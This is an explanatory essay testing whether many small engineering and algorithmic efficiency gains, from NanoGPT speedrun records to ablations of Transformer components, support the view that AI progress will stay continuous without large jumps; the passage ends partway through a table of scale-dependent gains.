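# Accumulated engineering improvements as evidence for continuous AI progress

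## The claim, its terms and its premises

Developers of AI systems keep finding cheaper ways to train and run them, such as writing faster code for a single operation, dividing a model among chips more efficiently, or making a small change to the training recipe. An engineering improvement is any change that gives the same result at lower cost or a better result at the same cost. Some forecasters treat the long record of such improvements as evidence about the future. They reason that if AI has advanced through many small gains, it will probably keep advancing smoothly, and a sudden large jump in what AI can do is unlikely.

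The NanoGPT speedrun, a public programming contest, shows engineering improvements accumulating at small scale. Contestants compete to train a language model to a fixed score for predicting text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, which is an average compounded speed-up of about 4.6 percent per record.

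The changes varied in kind and size. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early ones. Better tuning and a new way of encoding word positions cut the training time to 31.4 minutes, a new optimiser, Muon, cut it to 24.9, and an upgrade of the PyTorch software library later cut it from 13.1 to 12.0. By May 2026 an improvement could be tiny. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments before one idea saved 0.6 seconds, for a record of 81.2 seconds. METR rates Muon a breakthrough, but by its count the shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas.

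### How developers train a large model

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Developers feed it text in short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, the training program computes how wrong the prediction was (the loss), and the optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The process repeats with new text.

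Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for calculating the corrections. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, so training it takes about 740 million FLOP per token. A kernel is the program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a graphics processor (GPU). Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Two kernels can compute the same thing at quite different speeds, often because one reads from memory more than necessary.

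The largest models do not fit on one GPU, and training them on one would take centuries. Developers therefore use parallelism schemes, which are ways of dividing a model, its data or its training state among many chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes three. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and then pools its corrections with the other groups. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer across chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes small batches of text from one chip to the next. A large run mixes all three, and the chips spend some time waiting for one another. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook for training on up to thousands of GPUs, presents the schemes largely as ways to keep the GPUs busy.

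How busy they are has a number, the utilisation: the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Engineers also write "model FLOP utilisation", or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}}$$

Suppose a chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, and a model with 10 billion parameters needs 60 billion FLOP per token. If the chip processes 7,000 tokens a second, it does 420 trillion useful FLOP per second, so its utilisation is 42 percent.

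Published utilisation values differ widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts frontier models at 40 to 70 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the Beam model after its developers' optimisations, or 18 percent including the slow warm-up after each restart. These values are hard to compare because the peak depends on the chip and the number format. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, however, so a run at 42 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.4 from improving it, and a run at 21 percent at most a factor of 4.8. Gains from this source therefore cannot continue indefinitely on a given chip.

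### Systems, algorithmic and enabling improvements

A systems improvement changes how the hardware carries out a computation but leaves what the model learns essentially unchanged. Aster, an AI system for scientific research, made one in the speedrun. *Aster* (2026) reports that the system refined the kernels to load memory more efficiently and skip needless recomputation, and that the record fell from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

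An algorithmic improvement is a change to the architecture, optimiser or training recipe that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, the Muon optimiser makes better updates to the parameters, so the model needs less training to reach that level.

An enabling improvement makes possible a training run or a use that was not feasible before. Tensor parallelism did this for layers too big for one device's memory, where accepting a slower run would not have helped. Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, argues in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that much of the work on attention kernels and parallelism is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing". If he is right, this work is hard to include in a list of percentage gains, because there is no earlier cost to compare against. The speedrun cannot measure it at all, because contestants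 train a small model to a fixed score on fixed hardware, which the first entry could already do.

The boundaries are loose, since the same kernel may save a few percent on short texts and make very long ones feasible for the first time.

### Adding the gains up

Comparing a new optimiser with a new architecture requires a common measure. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with the improvement, using an amount of compute $C$, and estimate the compute $C'$ that a developer would need to match its performance without the improvement. The ratio $C'/C$ is the compute-equivalent gain, so the gain is 5 if the plain model needs five times the compute.

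In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure an improvement by how much compute it saves, and let that saving vary with the size of the run. They define the gain as a function $f(C)$ such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ does as well as the old method with compute $C$. If $f$ changes with $C$, the improvement is scale-dependent, and no single number describes it. Their chief example is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, measured against the older LSTM. Much of their evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure what it contributed.

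Gains multiply, provided they do not overlap. An improvement worth 1.2 and another worth 1.5 give 1.8 together. It is often easier to work with the log gain, the logarithm of the improvement factor, because log gains add where factors multiply:

$$\log(g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_n) = \log g_1 + \log g_2 + \dots + \log g_n$$

Measuring progress in minutes or on a log scale changes how much credit each improvement gets. The first improvement in the speedrun saved 13.6 minutes, or 31 percent of all the minutes saved by March 2026. On a log scale, it accounts for about 10 percent of the total speedup, and Muon for about 7 percent. The log scale is fairer here because it measures proportional speedups, and no one can save 13 minutes on a program that runs in 90 seconds.

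Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gains relative to a reference method. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the raw computation in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5 times a year and effective compute from pretraining more than tenfold, which leaves a factor of at least 2.2 a year for better algorithms. Systems improvements mostly count as growth in raw compute, because they let a developer buy more FLOP for the same money and time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) therefore gives kernels, scheduling and utilisation a separate term, and warns that without a fixed anchor, engineering gains are hidden in the definition of compute.

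### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has the most explicit measure of a discontinuity, which is the number of years of progress it represents at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. A metric had been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600 units, five years ago. A new development raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of a hundred or more large.

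A ten-year threshold for discontinuities is very high in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of ten billion. A laboratory that multiplied its effective compute by 100 overnight would have made two years of progress at once. AI Impacts would leave that off its list, though most people would still call it a jump. Finding "no discontinuity" on this measure therefore doesn't rule out some very unpleasant surprises, and anyone who claims that jumps are unlikely needs to specify what size of jump they mean.

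Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. They were not clearly progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence there is weak. An enabling improvement in AI can also be a large jump on one metric and not on another. Suppose the largest trainable model has been growing by 20 percent a year, and a new parallelism scheme suddenly allows one sixteen times larger. That is about 15 years of growth in model size at once, but it changes nothing for a developer who trains small models on a single chip. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero because, as its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains, the first unit of anything is infinitely many years of progress over none.

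A jump in level raises a metric suddenly, after which it may go on rising at its old pace. A change of slope makes the metric rise faster from then on, without a sudden step, as when the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. If AI systems sped up AI research, and each advance made the next come a little sooner, the result would not strictly be a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, however steep the curve became.

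Progress can therefore be both continuous and fast. A quantity that doubles every week can grow continuously, while one that stays flat for thirty years, jumps by half and then stays flat again is discontinuous but slow over the long run. Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, and the speed of a takeoff is a separate question from its continuity. Accumulated engineering improvements are evidence mainly about continuity. If small gains began to arrive ten times as often, progress would speed up without a jump, and no one could have predicted the speedup from the argument from accumulation.

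### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the argument runs:

1. AI has become more efficient through many gains, each small beside the total.
2. These gains arise largely independently and combine, so total efficiency rises smoothly.
3. Capability rises smoothly with efficiency.
4. The pattern will hold up to and through transformative AI, that is, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

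The conclusion is that a large jump in capability is unlikely.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the expectation of continuous progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has disputed it. AI Impacts finds no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such discontinuities are rare, though it regards the question as open. This argument reaches much the same conclusion in a different way, so a flaw in the four premises would not by itself be a reason to expect a jump.

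Testing premise 1 requires deciding what counts as one improvement. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, the fourth refined it, and the sixth spread its overhead across the chips, which could count as one improvement or three. Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 training code was the speedrun's starting point, divides progress very finely. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he discusses AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and credits the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, built bigger hard drives and wrote the tools for labelling pictures. Gundlach, by contrast, leans towards the view that a few great algorithms matter most.

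Premise 2 requires more than a large number of gains. If a hundred teams are waiting for the same new chip, or for one idea that makes their own ideas work, their gains will arrive together and the total will jump. The gains may also overlap, in which case multiplying them overstates the total.

Premise 3 links cost to ability, and the speedrun does not support it. After a 31-fold speed-up, contestants still train a model to the same score as at the start, and the savings increase capability only if someone uses them for a larger run. Davidson and colleagues do treat training compute as a good proxy for general capability, based on research on how performance grows with scale. But *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cautions that effective compute may be a less reliable guide, because algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the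 frontier. Karpathy's example also fits the premise poorly, because he traces AlexNet to a great many small insights rather than a single one, yet still describes the result as a leap.

Premise 4 extrapolates from a period in which people made nearly all the improvements. That has begun to change. METR found four speedrun records, the earliest from late 2025, that credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four were modest improvements, and METR could not tell how much humans had directed the agents.

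## The statistical argument that many small gains make a smooth curve

In *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* (2021), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked why progress in many domains seemed fairly steady when machine learning had produced few really important advances, each of which should have caused a spike in performance. He offered several tentative explanations, two of which amount to premise 2, that the gains come from many separate sources and their ups and downs largely cancel.

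One reason to expect smooth progress is that AI systems have many parts. Greenblatt uses aircraft as an example, though he says he knows nothing about them. If engineers work on every part of an aircraft at once, fast progress on the engines may make up for slow progress on the wings. He doubts that a neural network has enough parts for this, since architectures are fairly uniform and not very complex. But the rest of the training stack has many, including hardware, optimised code, the algorithms that spread work across chips, and a large number of settings to tune. He expects the stack as a whole to improve smoothly, which could make AI progress smooth for as long as computing power is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is a missing idea, cheaper training won't necessarily produce it in time to keep progress smooth.

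Total progress can rise smoothly even when all the discoveries concern the same component, as long as each has a low impact and a large, steady number arrive each year. A reader who found this the most convincing explanation added that high-impact discoveries tend to come early, because there are more ways to stumble on them.

Greenblatt also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve averaging. Progress may depend on how much the people in a field know, and people may learn at a stable rate. That could keep a field moving steadily even through bottlenecks, as may happen in mathematics, but he concedes this would be very hard to test.

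Carl Shulman, who writes about AI forecasting, made the averaging argument explicitly in a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that the ideas people have explored so far, including those in computer science, are "not so concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers fails as a first approximation. Under that law, the average of many independent draws tends to be close to its expected value. With thousands or millions of people contributing, he thought a sudden leap from one secret algorithm would be a further, very unlikely event on top of everything else AI might do.

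### How much averaging smooths

Suppose $n$ improvements arrive in a year, with log gains $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. Each gain has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, which measures how far a typical gain falls from the mean. Because log gains add, the year's progress is their sum, with expected value $nm$.

If the gains are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add as well. The variance of the sum is $ns^2$, so its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the expected total gives the relative spread of a year's progress:

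$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{nm} = \frac{s}{m\sqrt{n}}$$

The total of $n$ gains grows in proportion to $n$, but its fluctuations grow only with $\sqrt{n}$, and this difference accounts for all of the smoothing. If the gains vary so much that their standard deviation $s$ equals their mean $m$, forty gains a year, roughly the pace of the NanoGPT speedrun, give a relative spread of 16 percent in the yearly total. Four gains a year give a spread of 50 percent.

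These percentages apply to the log of progress. If a field typically becomes four times more efficient each year, a spread of 16 percent means that efficiency grows by a factor of 3.2 to 5 in a year within one standard deviation of the average. With a spread of 50 percent, the range is 2 to 8. A forecaster could plan fairly easily around the first range, but the second is wide enough that ordinary variation between years could look like a slump followed by a breakthrough.

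The same record can also look smooth when charted by year and uneven when charted by month. A field with forty gains a year has only about three in a typical month, so its monthly progress has a spread of about 55 percent.

The formula also assumes that the number of gains is fixed. Greenblatt specifies that this number should have low variance. If improvements instead arrive at random, averaging forty a year, some years will have thirty and others fifty, and the spread rises from 16 to 22 percent. With an average of four a year, it rises from 50 to 71 percent.

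### Shared causes

Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose every pair of gains has a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means no tendency to be large or small together and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The relative spread becomes

$$\frac{s}{m}\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With forty gains, $s = m$ and a correlation of only 0.2, the spread is about 47 percent. The forty gains smooth progress about as well as four or five independent ones would. Adding more gains hardly helps, because the spread can't fall below 45 percent.

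New hardware is a plausible shared cause, because systems improvements run out on any given setup. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that engineers might make a hasty first implementation 20 times faster, and might still make one that is already several months old 3 times faster. When new chips or larger clusters arrive, much of this work starts again. Many teams would then find their easiest gains, and later run out of them, at about the same time, so their improvements would not be independent.

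Gains that share a cause can still add up to a smooth curve if the cause is steady. If research budgets grow by half every year, every team benefits and total progress rises smoothly, but if budgets double one year and freeze the next, all the teams speed up and slow down together. Greenblatt's idea about knowledge may describe another steady cause, since a field's knowledge affects nearly every discovery in it but may grow at a fairly constant rate. Refuting premise 2 therefore requires showing both that many gains depend on the same thing and that this thing changes unevenly.

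Correlation in this sense differs from overlap, which researchers can measure with ablations. Overlap between improvements lowers their total gain but can make progress steadier, because if one team fails to remove a source of waste, another may succeed.

### Very large gains

Averaging also fails to produce a smooth curve when one gain is much larger than the rest. Suppose 39 improvements in a year each raise efficiency by 2 percent, and a fortieth raises it by a factor of 10. The 39 small ones combined multiply efficiency by about 2.2. The large one accounts for three-quarters of the year's progress on a log scale, and whether it arrives in December or the following January determines which year looks exceptional.

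Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. In one standard kind, the chance that a gain exceeds a size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so there is no finite $s$ to put into the formula. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the largest gain's share of the total still shrinks as the number of gains $n$ grows, roughly as $n^{1/\alpha - 1}$, but it shrinks very slowly when $\alpha$ is close to 1. Going from four gains to forty cuts that share by a factor of about 3 when $\alpha$ is 2, but only about 1.2 when $\alpha$ is 1.1. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the largest gain keeps a substantial share of the total however many others there are.

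Taking logs somewhat reduces the influence of large gains. The logarithm of a tenfold gain is only about 13 times that of a 1.2-fold gain. On a log scale, a single gain would have to be extremely large to outweigh hundreds of others.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that AI research has no unusual supply of very large gains. He calls this issue lumpiness, which Bergal (2019) explains as how far AI will advance through a few big improvements instead of a slow and steady trickle. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson cites a large literature finding that most of the value of innovation usually lies in many small innovations. He sees the same pattern in computer science and in AI so far. This fits his view that intelligence is a collection of tools that are not fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says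 that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that innovation in intelligence should be no different.

His main concern is whether one team could leap far ahead of the others, and he thinks this would take unusually lumpy progress. He does expect rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects that change to be spread across the world.

Yudkowsky offered a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go without using human games and surpassed the version that had learned from them. Hanson replied that one big gain in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This is fair if the earlier estimate allowed for an occasional event of that size, but if it gave such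 an event almost no chance, a single one is strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. The argument therefore depends on how probable a gain that large was under Hanson's distribution before AlphaGo Zero, and he doesn't give numbers.

Hanson proposes using citations to test whether machine learning is much lumpier than other fields. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a much lumpier field should have more unequal citations. Studies find that the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most research fields once one divides by the field's average. Hanson predicted that machine learning's citations wouldn't be more unequal, but he didn't run the comparison. He later noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however lumpy the field was. He thought this unlikely and suggested patent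 values as a more direct measure.

Even a favourable result would leave a gap, because ordinary lumpiness may still be considerable. The common citation curve is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. Suppose log gains in AI have a distribution of this kind, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the bell curve. Then

$$\frac{s}{m} = \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$$

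With forty independent gains a year, a $\sigma$ of 1 gives a yearly spread of 21 percent, and a $\sigma$ of 1.5 gives 46 percent. AI could therefore be no lumpier than other fields and still progress quite unevenly. Hanson's claim that very lumpy advances are "quite rare", which he repeats in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), supports premise 2 only if those advances also contribute little.

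One reader offered the first nuclear bomb as a counterexample to Hanson's argument. Many small improvements led up to the bomb, but the maximum yield of a nuclear device stayed at zero until all of them were in place, when it rose to 22 kilotons. Zero has no logarithm, so this rise can't be expressed as a log gain, and the formula for the spread doesn't apply. Averaging smooths a total when each improvement adds something by itself, but not when the outcome requires every part to work at once.

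### Amdahl's law

For one class of improvement there is a mechanical reason why large gains are hard to get. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If the part takes a fraction $p$ of the total time and an engineer makes it $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

A large speed-up in one part of training can produce only a modest speed-up overall. Suppose attention takes 20 percent of the time in each training step. A new kernel that is five times faster reduces that 20 percent to 4 and leaves the other 80 percent unchanged. The step now takes 84 percent as long as before, so it runs about 1.19 times faster. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.25 times faster.

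Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can greatly speed up the whole if that part takes a large share of the time. Attention takes a larger share of training time when a model processes long texts, and if that share were 80 percent, the same kernel would make training 2.8 times faster. Byrnes mentions that FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, apparently made some training setups three times faster and sped up others by less. A threefold gain is possible only if the operations it replaced took at least two-thirds of the training time.

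The law also means that the value of an improvement depends on what came before it. After the fivefold kernel speedup, attention takes less than 5 percent of the step, so further work on it would help little, and work on everything else helps more. Doubling the speed of the other operations would have made the original step 1.67 times as fast, but it makes the step with the new kernel 1.91 times as fast. The two changes together give a speedup of 2.27, more than the 1.98 from multiplying their separate gains. Engineers therefore have a reason to keep moving to whatever is now slowest, which spreads the gains across many parts, much as Greenblatt's explanation requires.

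An algorithmic improvement can avoid the limit described by Amdahl's law. A better optimiser reduces the number of training steps, which saves time on attention and every other operation in those steps. A faster chip can also speed up most operations at once. Amdahl's law is a good reason to expect small gains from individual kernels, but a much weaker reason to expect small gains from new optimisers or architectures.

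### How large a gain would count as a jump

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. These are often about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. He guessed that such gains now add up to perhaps 4x a year, compared with 1.68x a year in a paper his team published in 2020. Outsiders can't check these numbers, and Byrnes suspects that the annual figure counts some gains twice.

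If the fourfold trend is right, the number of years of progress in a gain $g$ is

$$\frac{\log g}{\log 4}$$

At 4x a year, a 1.2x gain equals about seven weeks of progress, a 2x gain six months and a 10x gain 1.7 years. Four gains of 1.2x and one of 2x multiply to slightly over 4x, which is an ordinary year. If a 10x gain arrives in the same year, the total is about 41x, and the 10x gain accounts for 62 percent of the year's progress on a log scale. Most people in the field would remember that year, but the 10x gain would still fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which at this rate is about a millionfold gain.

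The threshold depends heavily on the trend. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data, better learning algorithms have brought a gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 1.3x a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI stresses that such estimates are very uncertain and that better data may explain most of the gain.

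| Yearly trend | Years of progress in a 2x gain | Years of progress in a 10x gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.6 | 8.8 | 14x |
| 1.68x | 1.3 | 4.4 | about 180x |
| 4x | 0.5 | 1.7 | about 1 million |
| 10x | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10 billion |

A faster trend therefore means that a jump must be larger to count as a discontinuity under the ten-year test. One of Amodei's rare 10x gains would nearly qualify under Byrnes's estimate of the trend, but it would take about six of them at once under Amodei's own estimate.

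Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend as well as its speed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* estimates that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if growth was linear or exponential, as is usually assumed. If the trend was instead hyperbolic, climbing ever more steeply towards a particular date, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate would likewise count fewer jumps than one who expects a constant rate.

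### Smooth forecasts and smooth outcomes

A smooth forecast doesn't imply a smooth outcome, an objection that Christiano's critics raised in 2021. Suppose one field doubles its efficiency every year, while another has a 10 percent chance each year of a thousandfold gain and otherwise stands still. Both have the same expected log gain, so a chart of expected progress, which averages over possible futures, shows the same straight line for each. The second field's actual history would be flat with occasional jumps, and there is a 35 percent chance that it makes no progress in ten years.

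The law of large numbers closes this gap only if many gains contribute within the one history that actually happens. Shulman argues that past technology shows this is normal. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that past technology could show this about AI. An undiscovered algorithm that reasons as well as a human scientist on modest hardware may or may not exist, and he saw no reason why its existence should make bridges or steamships improve in larger steps. Yudkowsky compared the discovery of such an algorithm to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not.

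Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, answered that the comparison with bridges assumes little. It concerns how often someone finds a large improvement in something that many people are already trying hard to improve. The first flight greatly increased the height flown, which almost nobody was trying to raise, but it did not greatly reduce the cost of travelling a mile. Her answer is good for metrics that already attract a lot of effort, but weaker against Bensinger's algorithm, because a crowded field may still have overlooked something. As one reply to *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* points out, nothing guarantees that researchers search for AI discoveries efficiently.

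Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued over EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed about a quarter as much play as the best version of its predecessor, MuZero. Yudkowsky thought a gain of this size might refute Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the field had improved by about 4x, 2x and 4x in successive years, and didn't find that sequence surprising. How surprised he would be depended on how fast progress had been, how many people were working on the problem and whether they were trying to improve that measure. Few people were trying to learn Atari games from so little play. He expected far more people to be working on anything close to transformative AI, and said that a major AI application from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would count against his view.

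When asked about the invention of new algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of log progress on problems people care about, and relatively smooth improvement for the other 90. He was thinking of areas such as combinatorial optimisation, which he said he didn't know deeply, and he expected the share from jumps to be lower for problems people care about more. His guess fits poorly with Amodei's account of AI. If progress runs at 4x a year and jumps account for a tenth of log progress, they would amount to one 10x gain about every 17 years. A 10x gain every five years would account for a third of log progress.

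## Controlled experiments on which improvements mattered

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results for 231 language models on standard sets of test text to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. Much of the later work on algorithmic progress starts from this estimate. Over 2014 to 2023 that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues quote for 2012 to 2023. Many readers attributed the gain to a steady flow of new algorithms, which is the view in premise 1.

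The estimate can't show that the flow was steady, because Ho and colleagues assumed that it was. In simplified form, they modelled the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $t$ is time in years. The rates $g$ and $h$ represent algorithmic progress, which has the same effect as increasing the size of every model and dataset by a fixed percentage each year. Even if a single breakthrough in 2017 had produced the whole gain, this equation would spread it evenly over the period. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't isolate progress over short periods or from single innovations. When they allowed the rate to change once, progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. Splitting the period at other years made little difference.

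They also call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation. Nowhere in their data did they find a gain of even 10,000.

Another problem is that the equation assumes that all developers have the same algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers' algorithms differ, and that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the method attributes the algorithms' gains to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they can outperform competitors without it, the method overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in a case of the first kind and 93 percent in a case of the second.

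Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated that the exponent $b$, which describes how fast more data lowers the loss, is about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. This exponent is in the denominator of their estimated rate, so the rate could be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

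Agreement with other estimates is not good evidence for the number. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, and argues that they agree by coincidence. Two are about the cost of training, and the third is about the cost of running a finished model.

An experiment avoids Whitfill's problem, because the experimenter decides which algorithm gets which amount of compute.

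### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 3 percent the size of the NanoGPT speedrun model. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. They measured the compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, a level every version could reach.

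| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main operations instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD, a simpler one | Adapts the size of each parameter's updates | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44x |
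| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Changes a simple function applied inside each layer | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalisation step | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the learning rate during training | under 1.05x |

All of these gains are below 2x, as premise 1 predicts for individual improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report much larger gains than later comparisons do, so a tally of published claims would overstate the size of each step.

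The gains shrink further in combination. The team built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the team measured only 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7x gain, but the measured gain was 7.9x, about a third less than predicted on a log scale.

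Their explanation is that the parts of a modern AI model suit one another. By analogy, a Model T engine performs worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who tests it in a modern car will overestimate how much engines have improved. Repeating the test for every other part and multiplying the results counts some of the progress several times.

The size of this overlap is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many training runs. When the team compared individual runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7x, much closer to the 3.55x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Both results are still below that prediction, so any sum of log gains from separate ablations used to support premise 2 should at least be discounted.

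The experiments left out some improvements that are hard to test at this size, so the team used estimates from other research: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so they can have more parameters without more computation per token. Multiplying these estimates by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x. The estimate of 22,000x is about 290 times larger.

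### Two changes that grow with scale

Part of the missing factor could lie in how the improvements behave in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on web text. For each type they fitted the curve

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that extra compute lowers the loss faster. The modern Transformer had an exponent of 0.093, the Retro Transformer 0.089 and the LSTM 0.067.

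The LSTM therefore falls further behind as training runs grow. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3x at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes between them help by roughly the same factor at any size of training run. Even if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would only about double the modern version's advantage between $10^{15}$ FLOP and the largest runs of 2023. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the exponent.

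The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model named Chinchilla led to a more even split. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same increase in compute makes the model about 2.8 times larger and the dataset about 3.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules by calculation, taking DeepMind's formula for the loss as correct, rather than by experiment. The rules do about equally well near $10^{20}$ FLOP, but Kaplan's moves further from the best split as compute increases beyond that.

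Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for frontier training in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
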